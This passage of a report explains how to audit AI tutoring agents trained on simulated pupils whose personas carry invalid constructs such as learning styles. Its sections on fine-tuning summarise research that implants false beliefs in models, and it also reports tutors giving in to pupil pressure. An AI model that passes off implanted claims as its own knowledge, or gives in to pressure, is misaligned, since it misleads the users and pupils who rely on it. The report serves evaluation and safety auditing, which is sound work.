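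Both tutors gave in about 14% of the time, but to different kinds of pressure. GPT-5.2 gave in most often to pupils who wanted reassurance (18.1%) or cited an authority (16.8%), while Claude gave in most often to those who used misplaced jargon (17.9%). None of the lessons covered psychology, but a pupil who says a teacher called her a visual learner is also citing an authority, so an auditor should include pupils like her.

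The study also shows that LLM judges can miss failures. GPT-5.2 and Claude both scored the replies, and the researchers reviewed the 530 on which the two judges disagreed. They decided that the tutor had given in on 520 of them. As a judge, GPT-5.2 passed all 322 replies in which it had given in as a tutor. The researchers also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed and found 10 in which the tutor had given in. If the same share held for all such replies, the tutors' real failure rate would be about 23%. That estimate rests on a small sample, but it is a good reason for people to check some of the replies that a judge has passed.

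Models sometimes change their answers for reasons other than deference. In *Check My Work?*, Arvin (2025) gave five OpenAI models 14,042 multiple-choice questions, with and without a student's guess. A wrong guess lowered the smallest model's accuracy by up to 15 points. GPT-4.1 switched to an answer the student had mentioned in 6.2% of cases and to some other answer in 1.7%. The 1.7% is a rough estimate of how often answers change for unrelated reasons. Placebo labels provide the same kind of estimate in tests of personas.

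### False facts that survive fine-tuning

None of these studies trained a model on a false belief, but AI safety researchers have done so, partly to test detection methods on models with known faults. In synthetic document fine-tuning, an LLM writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents as if a false claim were true, and another model trains on them.

Slocum and colleagues used this method to implant 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They used 40,000 synthetic documents per claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One of the claims was an invented psychological construct, "Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring", a supposed unconscious tendency of traders to place orders at prices that follow a mathematical pattern. The researchers then asked the model to improve a trading program, hinting at the pattern without naming the construct.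 The model proposed building the construct into the software and cited the research of the construct's fictional discoverer.

The models mostly kept to plausible false claims when told to reason from first principles, and through four rounds of debate with another model. They gave up claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as the false law of gravity, more easily. When the researchers put a false claim in the prompt without training the model on it, the model often used the claim but dropped it when challenged.

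Some training documents opened with a notice that they were synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. Surprisingly, this weakened belief in only the most absurd claims. A different instruction, which told the model during training conversations that the claims were false but that it had to pretend otherwise, did work. Without that instruction, the trained model no longer held the beliefs.

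Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one small model to accept any claim placed in a special field of its prompt. Before this training, the model often went along with such a claim but nearly always named the prompt as its source. The researchers trained it on documents about thousands of false claims, putting the relevant claim in that field before each document. Afterwards, the model often presented claims that were not in its training as its own knowledge. On simple questions, the share of replies that did so rose from 9% to 65% after training on 100 claims, and to 86% after 10,000.

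An agent might learn a similar habit from personas. Suppose a tutoring agent reads a pupil's profile before every lesson, and the simulated pupil always behaves as the profile predicts. The agent might then learn to trust whatever a profile contains, including labels that were never in the training library. Nobody has tested this, but the possibility is a good reason to include an invented label in the tests.

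### How far this carries over to personas

Several of these results suggest that an invalid construct could carry over from simulated conversations into a trained agent. Slocum and colleagues found that conversations can implant a false claim as well as documents do, if the model trains on both sides of the dialogue. Training implants a claim more easily when the model already rates it as plausible, and learning styles must be among the more plausible myths to a model trained on what teachers write about them. The success of the "pretend" instruction is not very reassuring, because in a persona simulator only the simulated user is pretending, while the tutor is doing its normal job.

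There are also reasons to expect a weaker effect. Synthetic documents repeatedly state the false claim outright, which Slocum and colleagues found made implanting it more successful. A tutoring dialogue may only show a tutor drawing a diagram for a visual learner. The effect was also smaller when the model trained only on the assistant's replies, as PACE did. False beliefs typically appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and PACE trained on 1,200 dialogues. However, training repeatedly on a smaller set of documents also worked for plausible claims.

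The biggest difference is that Slocum and colleagues implanted isolated facts, while a matching rule is a habit of treating people in a certain way. They acknowledge that wider systems of belief may behave differently. Reinforcement learning could also teach the tutor this habit without ever exposing it to a statement that matching works. The experiments therefore make it plausible that a construct will persist after training, but an auditor can't use them to determine whether it has persisted in a particular agent.

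### Questions and ordinary lessons

The auditor should run every test on both the trained agent and its starting model, with the same instructions and settings, and repeat it several times because replies vary. The developer shouldn't see the test questions in advance, because training the agent on them would make the results less trustworthy. Sutradhar and Roger found that after they had rewarded a model for not naming the prompt as its source, they could no longer fully trust a test that counted how often it named the prompt.

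**Direct questions** come first because they are quick. They should include true statements, such as "pupils differ in how they prefer to receive information", since an agent that rejects everything would otherwise get full marks. The auditor can then argue against the agent's answers. *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026), which tests resistance to bad arguments, includes an example in which another program sends the older model GPT-3.5 Turbo the claim that Bill Gates, UNESCO and a Nobel laureate all support learning styles. The model's reply is vague, and its answer to a subsequent opinion check is "Don't know". Answers like this need their own category because they are neither an endorsement nor a correction.

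If the trained agent endorses the matching rule and the starting model does not, training has probably changed what the agent will say is true. If both models reject the rule, the auditor has learned very little about how the agent teaches.

**Applied questions**, like the teachers' questions above, assume the construct is valid. Each reply needs two marks, one for whether it corrects that assumption and one for whether it acts on the label. Richter and colleagues scored only the correction, so a reply could pass by noting that learning styles lack evidence and then listing activities for visual learners. A tutor that answers a nine-year-old with a good mixture of words, pictures and practice hasn't acted on the label, even if it doesn't tell her that learning styles lack evidence.

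**Ordinary lessons**, in which nobody mentions learning styles, show whether the agent sorts pupils by style without prompting. The auditor counts how often the agent asks for a pupil's style or assigns one. It can do this even if training seldom dealt with learning styles directly. Slocum and colleagues found that models brought up an implanted claim in conversations only distantly related to it, though less often when the training data also included ordinary text. If the agent does neither in 400 independent lessons, the true rate is probably below about 0.75% of lessons (three divided by the number of lessons, a standard approximation for a 95% limit).

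When an agent types pupils, the auditor should check which types it assigns. *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student–AI Dialogues* (2026) tested whether GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash could infer Felder-Silverman learning styles from short conversations. The models were not accurate enough to rely on and systematically favored some categories. A tutor with this fault might label nearly every child a "sensing" learner, and its teaching would then look consistent across pupils rather than matched to each one.

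### Label swaps and placebo labels

In a label swap, the auditor sends the agent two messages that are identical except for the psychological label, and compares the replies. For example, one message says "I'm a visual learner. Why is 3/4 bigger than 2/3?" and the other replaces "a visual" with "an auditory". Raters who can't see the labels record something concrete, such as whether the reply contains a diagram. They should not rate how well the reply "suits the pupil", because that score would assume that replies should match the label.

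A pupil who says "I'm a visual learner" is also hinting that they would like a picture, so a tutor that supplies one may only be granting that request. The auditor therefore needs comparison messages. One has no label, and another asks for a diagram without mentioning a type. Others use placebo labels, either a star sign or an invented type, as in "I'm a prismatic learner". Star signs have stereotypes of their own, so the invented label is a useful second control.

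Here are some invented results:

| What the pupil adds to the question | Replies with a diagram, starting model | Replies with a diagram, trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 42% |
| "I'm a visual learner" | 55% | 80% |
| "I'm an auditory learner" | 38% | 15% |
| "I'm a Scorpio" | 41% | 43% |
| "I'm a Leo" | 39% | 41% |
| "Please draw me a diagram" | 93% | 94% |

Replacing "visual" with "auditory" changes the share of diagrams by 17 points in the starting model and by 65 points in the trained agent. Swapping the star signs changes it by two points in both. The 15% share for auditory learners is the most telling figure. Giving visual learners more diagrams might just be polite, but the trained agent has also learned to withhold diagrams from auditory learners, who never asked the tutor to leave them out.

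Other patterns would have other explanations:

| Effect of the learning-style swap | Effect of the placebo swap | Probable meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Large in the trained agent, small in the starting model | Small in both | Training taught the agent to act on this label |
| Large in the trained agent, small in the starting model | Also large in the trained agent | Training taught the agent to act on labels in general |
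| Equally large in both | Small in both | The starting model already acted on the label, and training did not change this |
| Small in both | Small in both | No sign that the agent acts on the label in these situations |

The last row is weaker evidence than it appears if the auditor tested only short messages, because an agent may ignore a label in its first reply and act on it ten turns later, when the pupil is stuck.

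### When the pupil changes along with the label

Longer conversations need a simulated pupil who can respond to the tutor. The LLM playing the pupil fills in whatever the persona leaves out, so changing "visual" to "auditory" may also make the pupil older, more talkative or worse at fractions. If the tutor then teaches differently, it may be responding to the pupil's trouble with fractions rather than to the label.

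Lin and colleagues studied a closely related problem, which they call user drift. They gave simulated users a fixed age and sex and had them discuss a book with an agent that either praised or criticized it. Then, in separate branches of the conversation, they asked the users about things that discussing a book shouldn't change, such as their race, citizenship and politics. In an experiment with real people, both groups would give much the same answers because participants are randomly assigned to an agent. With many of the models, the simulated users' answers differed between the two agents because the model had inferred a different kind of person from the conversation.

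Their experiments kept the persona the same and changed the agent's behavior, whereas a label swap changes the persona itself. It is an inference that the same thing happens, but a fairly safe one, since the label is part of the text from which the model works out who it is playing. What the auditor observes is then roughly

observed difference = effect of the label + effect of everything else that changed with it

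An auditor can ask the simulated pupils questions whose answers shouldn't depend on learning style, such as their age or their last math result. Lin and colleagues measure the distance between two groups' answers by adding up the gaps between the percentages giving each answer and dividing by two. Suppose 50% of "visual" pupils say they did well in their last math test, 30% say average and 20% say badly, while the figures for "auditory" pupils are 35%, 35% and 30%. The gaps are 15, 5 and 10 points, so the distance is 15 points. Random variation alone produces some distance, so the auditor should also compare two batches of pupils with the same label. If those differ by only 4 points, the label has probably changed more about the pupils than their learning style.

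Adding detail to the persona can help if the detail is relevant to the task. In a survey experiment, Lin and colleagues found that general facts such as region, income and education at first increased the drift in several models, while facts closely related to the subject of the experiment tended to reduce it. For a lesson on fractions, the persona would specify the pupil's grade, reading level and understanding of fractions, and leave out hobbies.

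Another option is to replace the simulated pupil with a fixed script, so that both pupils send the same words apart from the label. This works for a few turns, until the script no longer fits the tutor's replies. It also doesn't stop the tutor from drawing its own conclusions from the label. A tutor might set easier problems for a "kinesthetic" pupil, so the auditor should record their difficulty as well as the number of diagrams.

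### Retraining without the construct

Label swaps show how an agent behaves, but any part of the training could have caused a difference from the starting model. To find out whether the personas caused it, the developer has to retrain the agent from the same starting model with the construct removed. The lessons, the amount of training and the reward should stay the same, except for any credit for matching.

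Deleting one field is rarely enough, since traces of the label can remain in the rest of the persona. The developer also has to replace any example dialogues from a tutor that knew the label. PACE's developers trained a version without the learning-style step, but their scoring was circular, so comparing it with the full version can't settle this question.

The developer can also train a third version of the agent on personas in which a placebo label with no teaching rule replaces the learning style. This keeps the personas about as long and as varied as before. If this agent copes with unfamiliar pupils as well as the original does, the developer can no longer argue that the learning styles were needed for variety.

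Suppose an auditor sends 400 prompts to the original agent and the same 400 to the agent retrained without learning styles. In each prompt, a pupil mentions a learning style and asks for help. The original agent chooses a method to match the style in 120 replies, or 30%, and the retrained agent in 48, or 12%. The difference is 18 percentage points. Treating the replies as independent, its standard error is

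√(0.30 × 0.70 / 400 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 400) ≈ 0.028

and the 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 12.5 to 23.5 points.

The retrained agent's personas never included a learning style, so the remaining 12% must have another source. This matching most likely comes from the starting model, but it may be coincidence, since a tutor that draws many diagrams will sometimes draw one for a visual learner. Cleaning up the personas would not remove it.

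The interval is too narrow if the prompts resemble one another. Suppose the 400 prompts were 40 questions, each asked ten times, and replies to the same question had a correlation of 0.3. The variance would be 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large, and the interval would run from about 7 to 29 points. Asking both agents the same questions and analyzing the replies in pairs may recover some of the lost precision.

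The calculation also ignores differences between training runs. Two agents trained on identical data can behave differently because of random choices during training, so one agent of each kind is not really enough. If three agents trained with learning styles had matching rates of 30%, 14% and 25%, and three trained without them had rates of 12%, 21% and 10%, the case against the personas would be much weaker. Large models are expensive to retrain, so a developer may have to repeat the experiment on a smaller one, and the result might not carry over.

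Even a perfectly reliable difference of 18 points would not show that pupils learn less. In the numerical model of the simulator, every real student had a 0.50 chance of solving the next problem with the visual method and a 0.40 chance with the auditory method. If the two labels are equally common and the extra matching falls evenly on both, 9% of pupils now get the weaker method, and the average chance of success drops by 0.09 × 0.10 = 0.009, or just under one percentage point. If the two methods work equally well, the average doesn't drop. If the tutor also stops offering diagrams to the same child for several years, the loss might be much larger. These tests can't distinguish between the three cases, and doing so would require lessons with real pupils.

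## Checking simulated users against real people

Lessons with real pupils are the surest way to find out whether an agent's habits help or harm them. Comparing simulated users with real people is also a way to check the simulation. Developers often ask experts to rate how realistic the simulated conversations look, but a simulated user can score well and still react to the agent in ways that few people would.

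### Why a realism rating is not enough

In one large collection of conversations, teachers helped simulated sixth-graders, played by GPT-3.5, with math problems. The teachers rated 79% of the conversations as typical for that age. But the simulated pupils produced 68% of the words, compared with 12% to 34% for students in records of human teaching. In *Can LLMs Effectively Simulate Human Learners?*, Martynova, Macina and colleagues (2025) analyzed the collection and interviewed 12 of the teachers. Eight said that some of their own pupils give up or go quiet when stuck, and one recalled that the simulated pupils always tried again.

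A teacher who rates one conversation at a time, like the psychologists who rated simulated patients with depression, can easily miss that nearly all the simulated pupils behave alike. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones may produce more varied pupils, but rating conversations one at a time still makes a lack of variety easy to miss.

Ratings also cover only the conversation that took place, whereas an agent in training tries many replies and learns from the user's reaction to each. Suppose one tutor gives away the answer, another asks a helpful question, and the simulated pupil replies "Oh, I get it now!" to both. Each conversation looks realistic, but training with this pupil won't teach a tutor to favor the question, even if real pupils learn more from it.

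### Fidelity and responsiveness

*StudentSim*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, measures fidelity and responsiveness separately. Fidelity is how closely a simulator's answer to a new problem matches a particular student's answer. Responsiveness is how often the simulator corrects a wrong answer after reading a tutor's guidance.

Researchers built simulators of 60 real students: 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 math students. In each subject area, they trained a small model on the records of many students, then adjusted a copy to fit each individual. For comparison, they gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a description of each student and told it to respond as that student.

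| Subject | Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | Fidelity, StudentSim | Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness, StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| English writing | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Math | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

In chess, fidelity is the share of positions in which the simulator chooses the move the player made. GPT-5.4 follows advice fairly well but seldom plays like the person it is portraying. Maia2, a model built to predict human chess moves, has a higher fidelity of 0.45, but it can't read advice, and its responsiveness is only 0.27. StudentSim does better on both measures. However, its chess prompt included Maia2's list of likely moves and GPT-5.4's did not, which probably accounts for some of its lead over GPT-5.4 in fidelity.

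StudentSim's 64% match with real students in math is less impressive than it looks. The students answered 70.6% of the fidelity questions correctly, so a simulator that got every question right would match them about 71% of the time. That simulator would be useless for training a tutor, because it would never need help. An auditor should therefore ask for a separate fidelity score on the questions the students got wrong.

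Responsiveness has a more basic limit, because it compares the simulator's answer with the correct answer from a chess engine, a teacher's correction or an answer key, rather than with a student's own reaction. A simulator that followed every hint perfectly would score 1.0. The Microsoft researchers argue that recording each student's reaction to each piece of guidance would cost too much, and that a tutor in training mainly needs to know whether its guidance had the intended effect. This is reasonable, but if real students corrected themselves after only 55% of hints, a simulator that did so 92% of the time would make teaching look too easy.

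To check a label such as "visual learner", the auditor needs to know how often real people with and without the label improve after each kind of teaching. An overall responsiveness score isn't enough, because a simulator could have the right average and still improve too much whenever the teaching matches the label.

### Big Five personas and real pupils

Martynova and colleagues suggest giving simulated pupils varied personalities, perhaps based on the Big Five, so that they show more emotions and different levels of engagement. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such personas predict what real pupils write. The researchers used online conversations between middle-school pupils and human math tutors. At each turn, a simulator read the real conversation so far and wrote the pupil's next message, which they compared with the real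 one.

| Simulator | Same type of action as the pupil | Same error, when the pupil made one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, general instructions | 50.0% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4.1 with a Big Five persona | 52.7% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4.1 with a summary of the pupil's behavior | 51.0% | 18.7% |
| Small Llama model trained on real pupils' messages | 66.7% | 6.6% |

An "action" is a move such as giving an answer or asking for information. The persona improved the match by less than three percentage points, even though an LLM had inferred the pupil's personality from the complete conversation, including the messages that the simulator then had to predict. A persona written before the lesson would probably help even less.

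The small model trained on real pupils' data did much better on actions, but it also rarely made the same mistake as the pupil. Only the summary helped much with reproducing errors, because it could reveal them in advance. The prompted simulators were slightly better than the trained ones at predicting whether an answer would be correct. Scarlatos and colleagues attribute this to the prompted simulators' tendency to answer correctly, as the real pupils did most of the time. StudentSim's math score has the same weakness.

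These results suggest that five trait labels are little help in simulating what a 12-year-old will type next in a math lesson. They aren't evidence against the Big Five as a theory of personality. The models were also poor at imitating individual pupils, such as those who wrote unusually long messages or kept saying they were helpless. Each real pupil received only one reply from the tutor at each point, so the records can't show how that pupil would have reacted to a different one.

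### When the agent meets real users

Simulated users tend to make an agent look better than it is. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, and had 31 language models play the same roles with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and up to 77.8% of those with a simulator. The simulated customers were too polite and gave too much information at the start. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers.

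Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona prompt based on these findings and tested it with GPT-5 mini on 50 tasks. Some behaviors became more human, but the overall human-likeness score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. This was a small experiment, and a better prompt might work. Still, a developer who adds an "impatient customer" field to make a simulator more realistic should measure the whole conversation again, because fixing one behavior can make others worse.

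That study tested a finished agent. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) varied the simulator used in training and then had people judge the resulting assistants. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of the same small assistant, each with a different simulated user. One simulator was a language model told to role-play a user. Another was the same model after further training on messages real people had written to ChatGPT-type systems. The judges and scoring criteria stayed the same.

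Suh and colleagues then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two of the assistants side by side, and to choose the better reply at each turn.

| Comparison | How often people preferred the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-play vs. untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the human-data simulator vs. untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
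| Trained with the human-data simulator vs. trained with role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's average score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that same simulator, but it produced no detectable benefit for people. The two results use different measures, so their sizes can't be compared directly. Still, a developer who saw only the simulated score would have expected users to notice an improvement.

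Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant with personas, which were short instructions such as "be impatient". On a benchmark of real users' requests, this assistant beat the untrained one 61.3% of the time, compared with 55.4% for an assistant trained with plain role-play and 68.4% for one trained with the human-data simulator. This gives some support to the argument that personas add useful variety. However, the personas described behavior, not psychological types, and the participants in the human study never used this assistant.

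The experiment by Suh and colleagues is close to what an auditor of invalid constructs would want, but it changed how the simulator was built. The missing experiment would change only whether the simulator's personas contain the doubtful label. Participants also judged which reply they preferred, and a pupil may prefer a tutor that teaches less.

Human data doesn't guarantee realism either. Zhou and colleagues tested UserLM-8B, a simulator trained on a similar collection of chats, and it scored 62.0 for likeness to people, below most of the general-purpose models. It sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Data from people asking a chatbot for help with an essay may be a poor guide to how people behave when returning shoes, so the human data should come from the setting in which the agent will work.

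In *MIMESIS* (2026), researchers trained a user simulator on human conversations and 13 realistic behavioral patterns. Agents trained with this simulator outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user when both were tested on nine unfamiliar simulated users. This suggests that the agents had not merely adapted to one simulator, although simulated users may all misrepresent people in the same ways.

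Only StudentSim extends the comparison to teaching. The researchers trained one chess tutor with StudentSim as the simulated student and another with GPT-5.4, rewarding each tutor when its guidance led to a better move. Eight competitive players then rated replies from both tutors and from the version before reinforcement learning, without knowing which one had produced each reply.

| Tutor | Replies without a seriously misleading error | Teaching quality (1–5) | Personalization (1–5) |
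|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Trained with GPT-5.4 | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained with StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The StudentSim tutor is clearly the best of the three, but its simulated student may not be the reason. Its reward also included penalties for misdescribing the board and for teaching in any way other than by asking questions, and the GPT-5.4 reward had neither. The penalty for misdescribing the board probably improved accuracy, and the other probably improved personalization, because the players rated personalization for an imagined student who prefers to learn through questions. Neither penalty has such a direct link to teaching quality, where the StudentSim tutor led the GPT-5.4 tutor by only 0.23 points. A fairer experiment would include both penalties in both rewards.

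The players also judged written guidance, and nobody measured whether a student improved at chess. The high personalization score shows that the tutor suited a stated preference, but it doesn't test the matching rule that students with that preference learn more from questions.

### Why consistency does not establish validity

A developer without any human data may instead check whether a simulated user is consistent. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*. The simulated user fills in a short personality questionnaire, then chooses what to do in 30 everyday situations and answers 18 open questions. The consistency score is the correlation between the traits the user reports and the traits it shows.

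For 75 celebrities and fictional characters, the researchers could compare this score with outside ratings from votes on a personality website. When an LLM had written the persona from the character's dialogue, behavior correlated 0.79 to 0.82 with the simulated person's own questionnaire answers, depending on the model, but only 0.53 to 0.61 with the outside ratings. Part of the gap may come from the votes, which are a rough measure of personality. But the same model produced both the questionnaire answers and the behavior, so its general tendencies can make the two agree.

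The consistency score ranked five ways of building a persona in much the same order as the outside ratings did, so it can help a developer choose between them. Zhang and colleagues state that it doesn't establish that personas resemble people or are useful in training. A persona based on an invalid construct, such as "left-brained", can get an excellent score by reporting that it loves logic and choosing the logical option in every situation, because all its answers follow from the same label.

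Work on "persona drift", in which a simulated person gradually stops behaving as described, has a similar limit. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) simulated students with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Repeating the full persona during the conversation reduced drift by 35% to 38%. Having a second model identify which symptoms had changed and write specific corrections reduced it by 87%. But the corrections aimed to restore the symptoms seen in the first four turns, when the simulated student had spoken only twice. If those two replies were a caricature of ADHD, the method would preserve the caricature. More consistency can even make a simulated user less realistic, as with the pupils in PATS, who seldom act out of character.

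### Testing a matching rule in people

A trial of a matching rule needs real learners who have the label and others who don't. For the rule that visual learners need diagrams and auditory learners need spoken explanations, it could work like this:

1. Before the lessons, label the pupils in the way the agent will. If the agent infers learning styles from chat, use its guesses, because a questionnaire might label different pupils. Keep the labels from pupils and teachers, since expecting a suitable lesson may itself improve results.
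2. Within each label group, let a computer randomly assign half the pupils to diagrams and half to speech. The content and the time spent should be the same.
3. Test everyone a week or more later, without the tutor. A test during the lesson may only show that the tutor gave good hints.
4. Have someone who doesn't know the labels or methods mark the answers, and compare the two methods separately within each group.

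The rule passes if each group learns more with the method the rule assigns to it, which is the crossover interaction described earlier. Pupils with mixed or mild preferences should stay in the trial if the agent will label them too, because dropping them would test the rule on a group with clearer preferences than the pupils the agent will encounter.

Such a trial has to be large. Let *g* be the true benefit of the matching method in each group, in standard deviations of the test score. To have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit in both groups, the trial needs about an 89% chance in each, since 0.89 × 0.89 ≈ 0.80. With the usual 5% significance level, the number of pupils for each combination of label and method is

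*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 1.25)² / *g*² ≈ 20.6 / *g*²

and there are four combinations. The second column of this table gives the totals.

| Benefit of matching (*g*) | Pupils needed, one method each | Pupils needed, both methods each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 330 | 80 |
| 0.3 | 920 | 230 |
| 0.2 | 2,060 | 520 |
| 0.1 | 8,240 | 2,060 |

The third column is for a design in which every pupil learns some topics from diagrams and others from speech, in random order. Comparing each pupil with themselves removes much of the variation between pupils. If pupils' scores with the two methods correlate at 0.5, the trial needs a quarter as many people. But a pupil who learns to draw fractions in the first week may keep drawing them in the second, which would hide a real difference between the methods.

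Testing only the interaction takes fewer pupils, about 785 to detect a benefit of 0.2 if each pupil is taught by one method. But that test can also come out positive when diagrams are better for both groups, so a developer who wants to justify matching needs to compare the methods within each group.

The researchers should decide in advance the smallest benefit worth having. If 2,060 pupils took part and the methods did equally well in both groups, the 95% interval for each comparison would extend about 0.12 either way, which is narrow enough to rule out a benefit of 0.2. With 80 pupils, it would extend about 0.6 either way, which is too wide to rule out that benefit.

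### When no such trial is possible

Few developers can recruit 2,000 pupils before they release a product. The cheapest substitute is existing records of real conversations, which can show whether simulated users write too much, give up too rarely or make the wrong mistakes. These records usually can't show whether a rule for matching teaching methods to pupils works, because tutors don't choose their methods at random. If tutors draw diagrams mainly for pupils who are struggling, diagrams will be associated with poor results even if they help.

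The next step is a small study with people. Zhou and colleagues recommend running most tests with simulators and giving people a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and both easy and hard cases. The developer then reports whether the agents rank in the same order with people as with simulators. The set mustn't be too small. With 40 independent conversations, a success rate of 64% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, as large as the gap between people and simulators that Zhou and colleagues found. With 175 conversations, the margin is about 7 points.

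Testing the agent with simulators it did not train with can also expose problems, and Suh and colleagues suggest this as a practical substitute for testing with people. Their assistant trained with a role-playing simulator scored 88.5 with that simulator, but 72.9 with one based on human data. An assistant trained with the human-data simulator scored 82.5 on the same test. A poor result is a useful warning, but a good result is weaker evidence about a label such as "visual learner", because every simulator may have learned the same stereotype.

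Once an agent is in use, its developer may be able to run the missing trial at modest cost. A tutor with thousands of pupils can, with consent, randomly assign them to one of two methods known to be acceptable and include a delayed test in a later lesson. A matching rule should keep the grade "untested" until someone runs such a trial, however well it performs in simulation. Experiments with people have already tested matching for visual and auditory learners, and a developer who wants to overturn their results would need a better trial.

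## Correcting and documenting a persona specification

Few developers will run such a trial, so most have to use existing evidence to decide what to do with a doubtful line in a persona. Deleting the line can be a mistake, because some real pupils call themselves visual learners and some real patients exaggerate.

### Four decisions

An auditor can keep a claim, keep it only as something the user believes or prefers, rewrite it as observed behavior, or remove it. One field may need several decisions. For example, "Visual learner, needs pictures" contains a preference, a learner type and a rule that instruction should match the type, and the evidence for each is different.

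| Decision | Evidence that leads to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Good evidence supports every claim the use relies on | "Hasn't learned to find a common denominator" |
| Keep as a belief or preference | People say it about themselves, but the type or matching rule behind it is untested or contradicted | "Says she is a visual learner" |
| Rewrite as behavior | Records show people doing it, but not why | "The Dramatizer" becomes "describes the pain at length and asks twice whether it is serious" |
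| Remove | Good studies contradict it, or nothing supports it and no real belief or behavior lies behind it | "Understands only from pictures" |

A claim can stay in the specification without high marks in all five columns of the grading table. For example, giving a simulated adult low conscientiousness requires evidence that the trait exists, lasts and predicts behavior. It requires evidence for a matching rule only if the simulator or the reward favors a particular way of treating people with that trait.

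Rewriting a label also takes evidence. A developer who replaces "The Dramatizer" with "calls minor pain unbearable" has only restated the old claim in plainer words. The claim remains untested until records show that patients with minor injuries talk like this, and how often.

### How the stakes change the threshold

Suppose that acting on a claim brings a gain *G* if the claim is true and a loss *L* if it is false. If *p* is the probability that it is true, acting on it pays on average when *p* × *G* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*, or

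*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

When a tutor decides whether to add a diagram, being right might save a minute of the pupil's time and being wrong might waste one, so the threshold is 50%. An emergency agent that discounts anxious patients' reports of pain avoids an unnecessary heart test when it is right, but may miss a heart attack when it is wrong. If missing a heart attack is 200 times as bad as an unnecessary test, the threshold is 200/201, or 99.5%, and claims about personality rarely deserve that much confidence.

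High stakes can also be a reason to keep a weak claim, such as that some patients play down serious pain. An agent that acts on this claim may order an unnecessary test, while one that ignores it may miss a heart attack. With the same numbers, the claim is worth acting on if its probability is above 0.5%. A medical developer could therefore reasonably train an agent with synthetic patients who understate their pain and leave out those who overstate it, even if both kinds were equally untested.

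The threshold is lowest in a stress test, unless the developer uses the results to choose which agent to release.

### One rewrite in full

Suppose an AI fractions tutor trains with a simulated pupil, ten-year-old Mia, whose persona includes the sentence "She is a visual learner and needs pictures." After studying records of real pupils, the developer replaces that sentence with: "She often asks for diagrams. When she adds fractions, she sometimes adds the numerators and the denominators, so that 1/3 + 1/4 becomes 2/7. She solves 6 of 10 such problems correctly."

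The old line didn't mention fractions, so the error and the success rate had to come from the records. A developer who invented these details would be replacing one guess with another, although a wrong success rate is easier to discover than a wrong type.

The rewrite also removes any built-in bonus for a particular format. This change belongs in the simulator's code rather than in Mia's description, because a language model given the sentence "Mia does not learn better from diagrams" may portray her as confused by diagrams.

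Let *p* now be Mia's chance of solving the next problem, which starts at 0.60. The old simulator updated it after each explanation with the rule

new *p* = *p* + *k*(1 − *p*) + *b* × *M*

Here *k* is the share of the remaining gap that a good explanation closes, *b* is the false bonus, and *M* is 1 if the format matches Mia's label and 0 if it does not. With *k* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.15, a good diagram raises her chance to 0.60 + 0.08 + 0.15 = 0.83, while an equally good explanation in words raises it to 0.68. The corrected rule has no term for the label:

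new *p* = *p* + *k*(1 − *p*)

Both explanations now take her to 0.68. If an explanation doesn't deal with the denominators at all, *k* is 0 and she learns nothing from it.

The corrected rule still allows one format to be better than another. Adding pictures to words tends to help beginners, for example, so the developer could set a higher *k* for explanations that include a diagram. But that higher *k* would have to apply to every pupil who knows as little about fractions as Mia does, including those who never ask for a diagram.

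The language model playing Mia could bring the bonus back by making her understand diagrams too well. To prevent this, a program can use *p* to decide at random whether she solves the next problem, then tell the model which answer to write. If another model has to judge whether the tutor's explanation dealt with the denominators, it should not see Mia's persona. The auditor can then repeat the earlier check for a false bonus.

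The judge's rubric and the retraining check have to change as well:

| Part of training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Visual learner, needs pictures | Often asks for diagrams; sometimes adds denominators; solves 6 of 10 such problems |
| Update rule | Extra improvement when the format matches the label | Improvement when the explanation deals with the error |
| Judge's rubric | "Adapts to the pupil's learning style" | "Finds the pupil's error and responds to it"; "takes requests for a format seriously" |
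| Retraining check | The new tutor scores higher with simulated pupils | The new tutor reacts to a label swap no more than its starting model does, and still grants direct requests |

The criterion about requests could create a new false bonus if the credit for drawing a diagram outweighs what the pupil loses by missing a better explanation. The judge can avoid this by giving the credit only when the tutor adds the diagram to its best explanation.

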